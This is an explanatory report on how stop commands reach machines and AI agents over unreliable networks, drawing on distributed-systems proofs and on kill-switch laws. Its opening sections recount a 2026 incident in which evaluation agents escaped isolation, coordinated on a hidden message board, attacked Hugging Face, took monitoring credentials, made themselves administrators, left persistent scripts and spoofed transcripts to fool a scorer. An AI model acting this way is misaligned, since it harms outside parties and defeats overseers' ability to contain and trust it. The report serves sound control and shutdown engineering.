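# Delivering Stop Commands Reliably Across Unreliable Networks

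## What a stop command has to cross

A stop command is a message that tells a running program or machine to stop. On a single machine, it passes along a wire or between two processes. When the work runs on thousands of machines, the command has to cross a network, where it can get lost, arrive late, or reach a machine that no longer behaves as its owner expects. Researchers in distributed-systems theory, the study of machines that cooperate only by exchanging messages, have worked on such failures since the 1970s and have proved that some guarantees are impossible. Their results apply to stop commands too. In this report, the controller is the person or system entitled to issue the command, and a recipient is a machine or program that should obey it.

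Many recipients of stop commands are now AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through software tools, often for hours with nobody watching. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to stop a large number of them. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

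Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, and about 700 joined the attack.

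How long containment took depends on which warning you count from. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, 54 days before anyone began halting the runs. On 27 June, 22 days before the halt, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agent traffic had brought down Artifactory, OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The alert that led to the halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later, and by 20 July they had blocked new launches.

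The shutdown's end time is no more certain than its start time. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload on the family of internal research models was shut down. They then found one more low-traffic checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

Most of those weeks were spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do, which network theory can't help with. No stop command ended the attack on Hugging Face. Activity had dropped by 13 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had finished. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that it contained an incident of its own on 28 July within about an hour of discovery. That incident came from 122 runs of a single challenge, ten of which went wrong. The hour does not include any time the agents were active before anyone noticed.

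OpenAI is building company-wide tooling to find and halt evaluation workloads by workload type, agent type or evaluation task, alongside a rule that staff pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Selecting by type helps because nobody can name tens of thousands of runs one at a time in an emergency, but it finds only workloads registered under the right label. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also terminated six pods (bundles of running software) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which the agents had created for themselves. A command to "all ExploitGym runs" would probably have missed them.

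### From the controller to the recipient

Suppose a responder selects every run of one evaluation and presses halt. A control service looks up the machines running them and sends each a message. A supervising program on each machine receives the message, ends the agent's process and sends back an acknowledgement, a reply confirming that it received the command or acted on it.

The control service can crash before it has sent the stop command to every machine on its list. If it crashes after reaching 4,000 of 10,000 machines, the other 6,000 keep working, and unless it kept a record as it went, nobody knows which ones they are.

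The network can lose a stop command. An overloaded switch may discard it, and the recipient sees nothing unusual. The command can also arrive late because it sat in a queue. Delays often happen when the command matters most, because runaway agents generate traffic. On 4 July, sustained high-volume agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. A stop command that shares a path with the traffic it is meant to end will wait behind that traffic.

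Messages can also arrive out of order. Suppose a responder sends "resume" at 10:00 and "stop" at 10:01, but "resume" takes a slower route and arrives second. A recipient that obeys the last message to arrive will go back to work. One defence is a latched stop, which keeps the recipient stopped despite later or repeated messages until there is a separate, authorised restart.

A partition is a network failure that splits machines into groups that cannot reach one another. Resending a stop command does not help until the connection is restored. Partitions complicate stopping agents because an agent cut off from its controller may still be able to reach other machines. In July, agents relayed their traffic through an application on Modal, a cloud computing service outside OpenAI. An agent with a route like that could lose contact with its controller and still have internet access.

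The recipient may crash after receiving the stop command. This looks like success at first, but many clusters restart failed jobs automatically. If the machine held the command only in memory, the agent resumes from its last saved state with no record of the command.

The worst case is a Byzantine fault, in which a machine may behave arbitrarily, including sending conflicting messages to different machines. On 19 July 2026, between the alert and the first halted run, agents gained full control of a machine underneath Artifactory. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and replaced the programs that answered connections to one test container with programs they controlled. A supervisor on a machine compromised this way could reply "halted" when nothing had halted. OpenAI does not describe any agent doing this to a stop command.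 The agents did try to falsify records, but the two accounts of how far they succeeded are not easy to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully spoofed parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The spoofing was always small in scale, and in the cases they saw, it targeted an automated scorer, not a human. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors.

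The acknowledgement then has to travel the same path in reverse. Until it arrives, the controller cannot tell whether the command was lost, the recipient has failed, or the reply was lost or delayed.

### How much silence tells the controller

What the controller can infer from silence depends on what is known about delays. In a synchronous network, a message takes at most a known time *d* to arrive, and the recipient takes at most a known time *p* to act. A command sent at time *t* therefore takes effect by *t* + *d* + *p*, and the acknowledgement arrives by *t* + 2*d* + *p*. If *d* is 0.2 seconds and *p* is one second, the agent halts within 1.2 seconds and the controller receives the acknowledgement within 1.4. If no acknowledgement has arrived by then, something is broken. A dedicated cable from an emergency button to a factory press comes close to meeting these conditions. On a line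 that sometimes drops messages, *d* has to include the time for resending, so *d* has no finite value if the line can drop any number of copies.

An asynchronous network has no upper limit on message delay. The command may arrive, but the controller cannot tell a slow recipient from a failed one however long it waits, so any timeout is a guess.

Real data centres and the internet fall between networks with a known limit on message delay and networks with no limit. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer described this as partial synchrony in 1988, in two versions. In the first, a fixed limit exists but nobody knows its value. In the second, a known limit holds only from some unknown moment onwards. The second version fits a congested network well. A stop command can take any length of time during the congestion, but the 0.2-second limit holds again once the congestion clears. A controller that keeps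 repeating the command will get it through to a working recipient, but there is no way to know in advance when.

Safety and liveness requirements behave very differently under these assumptions. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a recipient acting more than five seconds after the controller issues a stop. One log entry showing an action at second six is enough to show a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every stop command reaching every working recipient. No finite log can show a violation of this property, because the command might still be on its way. The guarantee is therefore weak, since a command that arrives months late satisfies it. Adding a deadline, as in a requirement to halt within five seconds, turns the requirement into a safety property and makes it much harder to meet.

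Another safety property is that no recipient halts unless the controller ordered it to. A violation is called a false stop. In an asynchronous network, a recipient cannot guarantee both this property and the deadline. Suppose an agent has received nothing by the end of second five. The controller may have issued a stop that is delayed, or it may have issued nothing. The agent has seen the same things in both cases, so it must do the same thing in both. If it carries on, it misses the deadline when a stop was issued, and if it halts, it commits a false stop when none was. Better software does not remove this choice, so someone has to decide which error the system will make when it receives nothing.

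### Three goals under one word

People who say they want to be able to stop a fleet of agents may mean any of three things, which differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest requirement to meet is halt on receipt, which means that each recipient halts when the command reaches it. This applies to each machine separately and needs no reply. Message loss, delay and network partitions can postpone the halt, but resending the command helps. A recipient that never replies may still have halted.

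A halt is confirmed when the controller knows it has happened, which requires a return message. An agent can acknowledge a stop command without having halted, and a report that it has halted may cover less than the controller assumes. Some ExploitGym agents left tripwires that went off when an agent submitted its task, and that sent information back to the board after that agent had stopped running. Others installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds. Ending an agent's process would stop neither the tripwires nor the script. Confirmation also failed, whatever the state of the network, when the family's workloads were reported as shut down and a checkpoint turned up six days later, on 29 July.

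The hardest stop to deliver is the joint stop, in which either all recipients halt together or none does. Halting none makes sense where a half-stopped system is more dangerous than a running one. If two robot arms are carrying one load, stopping only the left arm drops it, and a trading agent halted between a purchase and the sale that offsets it leaves its owner exposed. The rule would be wrong in an emergency like the one in July, where halting 600 attackers out of 700 is better than halting none. Halting attackers together is still useful, because a running agent can use whatever a halted one leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Computer scientists have known for half a century that no exchange of messages can guarantee a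 joint stop if the network may lose any of them.

These goals call for different machinery, so a demand for "a kill switch" is incomplete until it names one.

### What laws and guidance require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI providers to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off users and shut a system down. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI had disclosed the incident two days earlier, but the draft is dated 13 July, so the incident did not prompt the bill. *AI Kill Switch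 Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026), an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the bill as under deliberation.

After a serious incident, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary would verify the confirmation by audit, telemetry or inspection. The bill therefore requires both halt on receipt and a confirmed halt, and its check on the confirmation is unusually serious. It sets no deadline for the stop itself, and the closest it comes is a penalty of up to $20 million for each day of violation. Its definition of an incident excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July agents were taking a structured test when they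 broke into another company, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in would count as an incident.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. The article is more careful than the American text about what should follow the halt, but it sets no time limit and does not specify what the system should do if the signal from the button cannot get through.

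According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its central requirement that organisations should always be able to "halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately". As both articles describe it, the advice sets no time limit for "immediately" and has no rule for an agent that loses contact with its controller. Because stopping the agent's process may not be enough, the NCSC advises that operators should also be able to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the infrastructure that runs the model. An agent that gets its decisions from a model on another machine cannot make new ones without that link, and the operator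 can cut it without the agent's cooperation. However, scripts already running on the agent's machine would continue, and if the stop command and its acknowledgement use the same link, cutting it would block them too.

So none of the three covers the case where the order goes out but part of the fleet is unreachable. Under the American bill, a company in that position could halt nine-tenths of its machines within seconds and keep resending the command to the rest, but it could not truthfully confirm the shutdown until the network partition healed. The bill has no rule on whether the unreachable machines should keep working in the meantime.

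## Why acknowledgements cannot make a joint stop certain

Suppose the two robot arms are carrying a steel beam, and each arm has its own computer. The computers exchange messages over a radio link that sometimes loses them. When someone presses a stop button on the left arm, the left computer has to make sure the right arm halts too, or the beam falls. It could send the command, wait for an acknowledgement and then halt its own arm, but no number of acknowledgements can guarantee that both arms stop.

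Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the proof in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as their example. *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) replaced the gangsters with generals, and computer scientists now call the problem the two generals problem or the coordinated attack problem. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army camp on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. On this night, he gets through every time. Halpern and Moses ask how long the generals need to arrange an attack.

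Acknowledgements cannot make a joint stop certain, because whoever sent the latest message does not know whether it arrived. Suppose two generals, A and B, must attack together. A sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack unless he knows that B received the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for it, so B will not attack until he knows that it arrived. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the same problem recurs with each new message.

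### Removing the last message

The story shows only that one style of protocol fails. To rule out every protocol, start with what the arms have to do:

- Neither arm ever halts without the other.
- If nobody presses the button, neither arm halts.
- If somebody presses the button and every message gets through, both arms halt.

Suppose a programmer claims to have met all three requirements with three messages. The left computer sends "halt at noon", the right one replies "agreed", and the left one replies "got your agreement". If all three arrive, both arms halt at noon.

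Now suppose the network loses the third message. The left computer sent that message and was due no reply, so it receives the same inputs as when all three messages arrive. A program given the same inputs does the same thing, so the left arm halts. The right arm must then halt too, or the beam falls. The protocol therefore works with only the first two messages delivered, so the third is unnecessary.

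Next, suppose the network loses the second message and everything after it. As before, the right computer has received "halt at noon" and sent "agreed", so the right arm halts. The left computer, having received no reply, may send something different, but the network loses that too, so it cannot change what the right arm does. The left arm has to halt with the right arm, so both halt even though only the first message was delivered.

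In the final case, the network loses the first message too. The left computer has the same information as in the previous case, so the left arm still halts, and the right arm must also halt at noon even though its computer has received nothing all morning. But the right computer also receives nothing on a day when nobody has pressed the button and the link is down. It cannot distinguish the two days, so the right arm halts on both. On the second day this is a false stop, which violates the second requirement.

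The same argument works for any number of messages, so a protocol with 50 messages takes 50 steps to unravel. It requires only that a message could have been lost. The generals' messenger arrived every time, and they still could not attack. The argument assumes that the programs are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same action.

Any two of the three requirements are easy to meet together. Arms that never halt satisfy the first two. Arms that both halt at noon every day, whether or not anyone presses the button, satisfy the first and third. If the left arm halts when someone presses the button and the right arm halts when the command reaches it, they satisfy the second and third, but eventually a command will be lost or delayed, only one arm will halt in time, and the beam will drop.

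### How much each machine has to know

Halpern and Moses conclude that the generals lack a particular kind of knowledge, and they define knowledge so that the word can apply to a machine. A machine's history is everything it started with, sent, received and read off its clock. The machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible run of the system that would have given it the same history. By this definition, the left computer does not know that its last message arrived, because a run in which the message was lost would have given it the same history.

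Knowledge comes in levels. *Eφ* means "everyone knows *φ*", where *φ* is a fact such as "someone has pressed the stop button". *E*²*φ* means that everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*, and so on. *φ* is common knowledge, written *Cφ*, if *E*ᵏ*φ* holds for every *k*. When "halt at noon" arrives, both computers know that someone has pressed the button. When "agreed" arrives, the left computer also knows that the right one knows, which completes the second level. The arrival of "got your agreement" completes the third. Each delivered message adds at most one level.

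Some tasks need only finitely many levels of knowledge. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses use, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Suppose Alice and Bob are the muddy ones. Each already knew that someone was muddy, but Alice did not know that Bob knew, because if her own forehead were clean he would see no mud. The announcement supplies this second level by telling her that Bob knows. Both answer "no" the first time, each works out from the other's "no" that their own forehead is muddy, and both answer "yes" the second time. With *k* muddy children, *k* levels are enough.

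If the father had taken each child aside instead of speaking to all of them at once, the same words would have taught them nothing useful. Sending each machine its own copy of a stop command is much closer to taking each child aside.

If a protocol guarantees that the arms halt together or not at all, then "both arms are halting" is common knowledge between the two computers whenever it is true. A computer that halts its arm knows that the other arm is halting at the same instant, so whenever both arms halt, both computers know it. Since this holds in every run, each computer also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

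Messages cannot produce common knowledge if the network may lose them. Halpern and Moses make two assumptions about such a network. From any moment on, it is possible that no more messages arrive, and a machine that receives nothing must allow that none of its own messages arrived. Their Theorem 5 states that the same things are common knowledge in any run as in a run with the same starting conditions and clock readings in which no message has arrived. The proof removes delivered messages one at a time, starting with the last. If something is common knowledge, every machine in the group knows that it is, so any one machine's history is enough to determine whether it is common knowledge. Removing the last delivered message leaves some machine's history unchanged, so what is common knowledge stays the same.

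The theorem still allows some common knowledge. If all the machines can read one shared clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. But the generals start with no plan, and without messages they do not attack. Halpern and Moses therefore conclude that any correct protocol guarantees that "neither party ever attacks (!)".

### When messages are only slow

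The arms still cannot guarantee a simultaneous halt even if the network, though asynchronous, is certain to deliver every message eventually. Halpern and Moses's proof depends only on which messages have arrived so far. At noon, a message that will arrive at one o'clock has had no more effect than one that will never arrive, so the proof applies unchanged.

Even a tight limit on delay does not always solve the problem. In another of their examples, a machine called R2 sends D2 a message without a timestamp. Both machines know that it arrives either immediately or after exactly *ε* seconds. If *ε* is 50 milliseconds, R2 cannot be sure that D2 has the message until 50 milliseconds after sending it. D2 has to allow for the message having arrived immediately, in which case R2 will not be sure until 50 milliseconds after D2 received it. But R2 has to allow for D2 having received it late, so R2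 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has it only 100 milliseconds after sending it. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another 50 milliseconds. The machines complete 20 rounds in a second and 72,000 in an hour, but common knowledge requires infinitely many.

Uncertainty about the delay causes the problem, regardless of how long the delay is. If the message always took exactly 50 milliseconds to arrive, the fact that it was sent would become common knowledge 50 milliseconds after sending.

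Few machines need to halt at the same instant, though. Halpern and Moses also analyzed weaker requirements, such as halting within a fixed time of each other, or halting eventually if the other one does. For machines that keep running when they receive no message, their results are as follows.

| Network | Halt at the same instant | Halt within a fixed time of each other | Each halts eventually if the other does |
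|---|---|---|---|
| May lose any message | No | No | No |
| Delivers every message, with no limit on delay | No | No | Yes |
| Delivers every message within a known limit | Not if the delay varies and there is no shared clock | Yes | Yes |
| Delivers every message within a known limit, with an exact shared clock | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top right-hand "No" is the most surprising. If the network can lose any message, no protocol can guarantee even that the right arm will eventually halt if the left arm does. The left computer could keep sending the command forever, but that works only if a copy eventually arrives, and this network may lose every copy.

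The third row describes a good factory network. If the left arm halts when it sends the command and the right arm halts when it receives it, up to 50 milliseconds later, arms moving at half a metre per second end up at most 25 millimetres out of step, ignoring braking. A mechanical engineer would have to judge whether the beam would survive that.

### Stops that escape the proof

An ordinary stop command does not have this difficulty. The argument infers that the right arm must halt because the left arm does, and that inference depends entirely on the requirement that neither arm halts alone. Without that requirement, the argument fails at its first step, because there is no contradiction if the left arm halts while the right arm carries on because its command has not arrived.

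So this mathematics does not rule out halt on receipt, which is usually all that is needed to stop a fleet of runaway agents. Each recipient only needs to know that the command exists, and one delivered message is enough for that.

If a recipient halts and then replies, the controller needs to receive only one reply to know that the halt happened. The recipient will not know whether the reply arrived, but it doesn't need to, because it has already halted. If the reply is lost, the controller remains unsure whether the recipient halted, even though it did.

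A careless design can bring the problem back. Suppose the program supervising an agent receives "stop", asks the controller to confirm and keeps the agent running until the confirmation arrives. This guards against halting by mistake, but the halt now depends on three deliveries instead of one. If the controller also does not treat the stop as final until it learns that its confirmation arrived, the two face the same problem as the generals. Recipients should halt first and seek confirmation afterwards, unless it is dangerous for one to halt without the others.

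When it is dangerous for one machine to halt alone, adding machines doesn't make the problem easier, because the theorem applies to any group of two or more. It sometimes helps to stop using a network for that part of the job. Halpern and Moses point out that when processors share a memory and what they know depends only on its contents, all the levels of knowledge collapse into one. A single computer that drives both arms doesn't need agreement from another machine. Similarly, one program in a trading system can make both the purchase and the sale that offsets it, instead of leaving them to two agents on separate machines.

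### Clocks and agreed times

When a joint stop has to cross a network, designers must compromise. The lecture slides *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* (Almeida, 2013) describe the choice as assuming more about the system or demanding less of it.

A shared clock combined with a firm limit on delivery time is an example of assuming more. Say the limit is 0.2 seconds and the left computer sends "sent at 12:00:00, halt at 12:00:01". At 0.2 seconds past noon, both computers know that the message has arrived, both know that the other knows, and so on through every level. This works because the message states when it was sent, so the right computer does not need to know how long it took to arrive. Both arms then halt at 12:00:01 without any acknowledgement.

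Real clocks disagree slightly. Halpern and Moses allow for this by adding the largest possible disagreement between the clocks to the delivery limit and having each machine act when its own clock shows the agreed time. If the clocks differ by up to a millisecond, the arms halt within a millisecond of each other, in which time an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a millimetre. They also prove that, strictly speaking, no practical system can attain new common knowledge, because there is always some uncertainty about exactly when a machine started or a message arrived. The same is true of people, such as the muddy children, who take in their father's words at very slightly different moments. Halpern and Moses explain that most coordination still works because it only requires the participants to act close enough together in time.

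The limit on delivery is much harder to obtain, and excellent clocks cannot make up for its absence, because Theorem 5 applies even to machines whose clocks agree perfectly. If the network may lose the message, one arm may reach the scheduled stop time without having received the message.

The other option needs no message. Before the arms start work, an engineer loads "halt at 17:00" into both computers. At 17:00 it is common knowledge that it is 17:00, and both arms halt, even if the radio link has failed. This gives up the second requirement, since the arms will halt whether or not anyone wants them to at that moment. Designers use the same idea when they make a machine's permission to run expire.

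But extending an agreed time raises the same problem. Suppose at 16:50 the operator wants both arms to carry on until 18:00. The arms now need messages to carry on together, and without them they halt at 17:00. The earlier proof still applies, with "halt" and "carry on" exchanged. The sender of the last message carries on whether or not it arrives, so the other arm must too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, until both arms carry on past 17:00 with no message delivered, which contradicts the agreement to halt. An extension can therefore reach one arm and miss the other. The agreed time does guarantee that, if no extension is sent, the arms halt together.

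### Choosing a round at random

A weaker requirement can allow a small chance that one arm halts alone. The left computer can send ten copies of "halt at noon" and halt its arm at noon regardless. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the right computer misses all ten about once in 10²⁰ attempts. That figure doesn't apply if the cable is severed, because all ten copies are then lost together.

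Varghese and Lynch (1992), in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, asked what a protocol can achieve with no assumption about which messages are lost. In their model, the machines exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*, and then each decides whether to act. An adversary chooses in advance which messages the network loses and cannot see the machines' random choices.

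Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) describe the algorithm in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*. Before the first round, one machine draws a secret key at random from the numbers 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Every machine also keeps a count called its information level, which starts at 0. The level rises to 1 once the machine has heard from all the others, directly or through another machine, to 2 once it has heard that all the others have reached 1, and so on. After the last round, a machine acts if it knows that every machine initially favoured acting and its level is at least the key.

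Suppose two arms are both in favour of halting and there are ten rounds. If every message arrives, both arms reach level 10 and halt, because no key exceeds 10. To make only one arm halt, the adversary lets everything through for six rounds, delivers only the message to the left arm in the seventh, and blocks everything afterwards. The left arm ends at level 7 and the right arm at level 6. If the key is 6 or less, which happens 60% of the time, both halt. If it is 8, 9 or 10, both carry on. The left arm halts alone only if the key is exactly 7, which happens 10% of the time.

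The adversary can't do better, because the two levels never differ by more than one and only one key falls in the gap. If it could read the key, it could split the pair every time, so the messages have to be encrypted if anyone hostile might be listening. If both directions fail at once between two rounds, the levels are equal and the pair is not split.

A 10% risk is high when a beam could fall. Drawing the key from 1 to 100 while keeping ten rounds cuts the risk to 1%, but then the arms usually carry on even when every message arrives, because they can't get past level 10 and the key is usually higher. The table is based on 0.2 seconds per round.

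| Rounds | Key drawn from | Time taken | Highest chance that one arm halts alone | Chance that both halt if every message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 2 seconds | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 to 100 | 2 seconds | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 20 seconds | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 200 seconds | 0.1% | 100% |

No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Here *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of a split, not a delay. If no messages arrive, neither arm may halt, because the other may have been against it. If one first-round message reaches only the right arm, the left arm has still received nothing, so its chance of halting remains zero. The right arm's chance can then be at most *ε*, since a larger gap between the two would make splits more likely than *ε*. If the left arm also receives its first-round message, the right arm has the same information as before, so its limit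 stays at *ε*. The same reasoning with the arms exchanged limits the left arm to *ε*. Each further round raises the limit by at most *ε*, so after *R* rounds the chance of halting is at most *R* × *ε*. With ten rounds and a 1% risk of a split, that is 10%, and a guaranteed halt when all goes well requires *ε* to be at least 1/*R*.

Varghese and Lynch had proved a minimum of 1/(*R* + 1), or about 9.1% for ten rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved in a June 2026 preprint that 10% is the best possible.

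They also connected the algorithm to the levels of knowledge. A machine at information level *n* knows that everyone knows, to a depth of *n* − 1 and no deeper, each machine's initial input. Common knowledge would require every level. The algorithm requires only one level, picked at random, and the adversary can stop the machines' progress at any level but does not know which one was picked.

A weak delivery guarantee might reduce the risk a great deal. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum studied a model in which at least one message gets through in every round. In that model, the risk after R rounds is at least a constant times 1/3ᴿ, which for ten rounds is the constant divided by 59,049. They do not give an algorithm that achieves this lower bound.

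Under the rules of this problem, one machine that starts with a vote against acting blocks the action for all of them. If acting means halting, the operator must get the stop order to every machine before the rounds begin, which was the original difficulty. But the algorithm works the same way whatever the action is, so acting can instead mean carrying on. A machine that has received a stop order then votes against carrying on, and all the machines halt. They halt even if the network loses every message, because none can carry on without first receiving confirmation that every machine voted to do so. This makes the joint stop certain, but when nobody orders a stop and the network loses some messages, one arm may halt while the other carries on.

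## Getting a stop command to one machine

A machine that halts on receipt needs only one copy of the stop command to arrive. If the network loses messages, the controller can resend the command until it receives an acknowledgement. The machine halts on the first copy but still acknowledges later copies, because the network may have lost its earlier acknowledgements.

This method assumes the link is fair, which Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (1997), in *Heartbeat*, define to mean that a message sent infinitely often is received infinitely often. Suppose the link is fair in both directions, neither machine crashes, and no acknowledgement ever reaches the controller. The controller then keeps sending forever, so the recipient receives infinitely many copies and sends infinitely many acknowledgements. A fair link would deliver infinitely many of those, which is a contradiction, so an acknowledgement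 must eventually arrive. Because the recipient sends one only after receiving the command, the command must have arrived too. The network in the two generals problem is not fair, because it may lose every message.

Fairness guarantees eventual delivery but sets no deadline. A fair link may lose the first million copies, as long as it keeps delivering some of the later ones. Sending that many at one per second takes eleven and a half days. A permanent partition violates the fairness assumption, and Aguilera and colleagues exclude it from their model.

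Resending also produces duplicates. A second "stop" does no harm to a machine that is still halted, but it can cause a false stop if it arrives after somebody has restarted the machine. To prevent this, the controller can put the same identifier on every copy of a command, so that a machine that has already acted on one copy replies to later copies without acting again.

### Giving up on a silent recipient

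If the recipient crashes before it answers, the controller will keep sending forever. Aguilera and colleagues call a protocol quiescent if it eventually stops sending messages. They proved that on an asynchronous network where the recipient may crash, no quiescent protocol can guarantee delivery to a working recipient unless the sender has some means of detecting failure. This is true even if the link loses only a finite number of messages.

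Suppose that on Monday the recipient crashes before the command goes out. The controller sends 500 copies, receives no reply and stops sending, as a quiescent protocol eventually must. On Tuesday the recipient is working, but the network loses the first 500 copies and anything the recipient sends unprompted. The controller has the same information as on Monday, so it stops again, even though the network would have delivered copy 501. A limit of five million copies would fail in the same way, because the network could lose that many too.

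A failure detector is a service that gives machines hints, possibly wrong, about which other machines have crashed. Most detectors output a list of suspects. If the list eventually becomes correct and stays correct, the controller can resend only to machines that are not on it. Nobody can build such a detector on an asynchronous network. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (2000) showed in *On Quiescent Reliable Communication* that no weaker list of suspects is enough.

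Their alternative, the heartbeat detector, produces counts instead of a list. Each machine regularly sends an "I am alive" message, and the others count how many they receive from it. The controller resends the stop command only if the recipient's count has risen since the last copy. While the recipient is working, its count keeps rising, so the controller keeps sending until the fair link delivers the command. If the recipient crashes, its count stops rising and the controller stops sending. The heartbeats never end, but every program on the network can share one heartbeat service. *Using the heartbeat failure detector for quiescent reliable communication and consensus* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1999) extended the approach to networks that can partition.

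The heartbeat detector limits unnecessary traffic, but it cannot show whether a silent recipient has stopped. If the heartbeat count has been stuck at 8,112 for ten minutes, the machine and its agent may have crashed, or the machine may be on the far side of a network partition with its agent still working. On a dashboard, "halt not confirmed" would be more accurate than "offline", which encourages staff to assume a crash.

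Quiescence has little value for stop commands anyway. Sending a 200-byte command every second to 10,000 silent machines uses 16 megabits per second, which is very little for a data centre. Giving up on a machine is also riskier in practice than in the 1997 model, where a crashed machine never recovers, because real clusters restart failed machines and their jobs. A controller should therefore store a stop order for as long as it is in force, and a machine that restarts should request outstanding orders before it runs anything.

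### Several copies and one outage

A controller facing a deadline may send several copies at once instead of waiting for a reply to each. If the network loses each copy independently with probability *p*, it loses all *k* copies with probability *p*ᵏ. The table compares two links that each lose 1% of messages on average. One loses messages at random, and the other is completely down for 1% of the time and otherwise loses nothing.

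| Copies sent together | Chance of losing all, random losses | Chance of losing all, outages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a network loses 1% of messages at random, a controller that sends one copy of a stop command to each of 10,000 machines should expect about 100 of them to miss it. If it sends three copies to each machine, the chance that any machine misses the command is about 1%. Extra copies don't help during an outage, because they all go over the same dead link.

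Real links have both problems. If a link is down for a fraction *q* of the time and otherwise loses each message at random with probability *p*, the chance of losing all *k* copies is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ. For a link that is down 86 seconds a day, *q* is about 0.1%, so three copies all fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and ten copies do no better. An engineer who measures average loss and cubes it will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

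Spreading the copies out helps if the outage is shorter than the interval between the first copy and the last. Copies sent at 0, 1, 10 and 60 seconds will get the command through a 30-second outage, but it will arrive a minute late. Extra copies on the same link can therefore help meet a five-second deadline only if outages last less than five seconds. A second route can help with longer outages if the two routes do not share a switch or a power supply.

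To avoid flooding a congested network, many programs double the wait after each failed attempt. If the first wait is one second, they send copies at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds. If the link recovers at 32 seconds, the stop command doesn't reach the recipient for another 31 seconds. For stop commands, it makes sense to cap the wait at a few seconds.

### What an acknowledgement can attest

Suppose a stop command reaches a machine whose agent pays invoices. The reply could mean any of four things:

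- The machine has received the command. Network software often sends this reply automatically, even if the supervising program has frozen.
- The supervisor has accepted the command. It has checked that the command came from the controller and has undertaken to carry it out, but the agent may still be making payments.
- The agent will begin no new actions. A payment it started a second earlier may still be going through.
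- The agent's earlier actions have finished. Each payment has either completed or failed, and nothing the agent started is still running.

A supervisor can send these as separate replies, since the last may come minutes or hours after the first. The controller should keep resending the command after it gets the first reply. If it stopped then and the supervisor crashed before acting on the command, the command would be lost. It can safely stop resending once the supervisor has accepted the command and written it to disk, where it will survive a restart.

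A recipient can also refuse a stop command, and an explicit refusal is more useful than silence because the operator at least knows to try something else. *CancelTask* describes how an interface from Anduril, which makes military drones and the software that directs them, handles cancellation requests. If the system has not yet sent the task to an agent, it cancels the task immediately. Otherwise it forwards the request to the agent, which decides whether cancellation is possible. An agent that cannot cancel must report the rejection and explain why.

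### Latched stops and late messages

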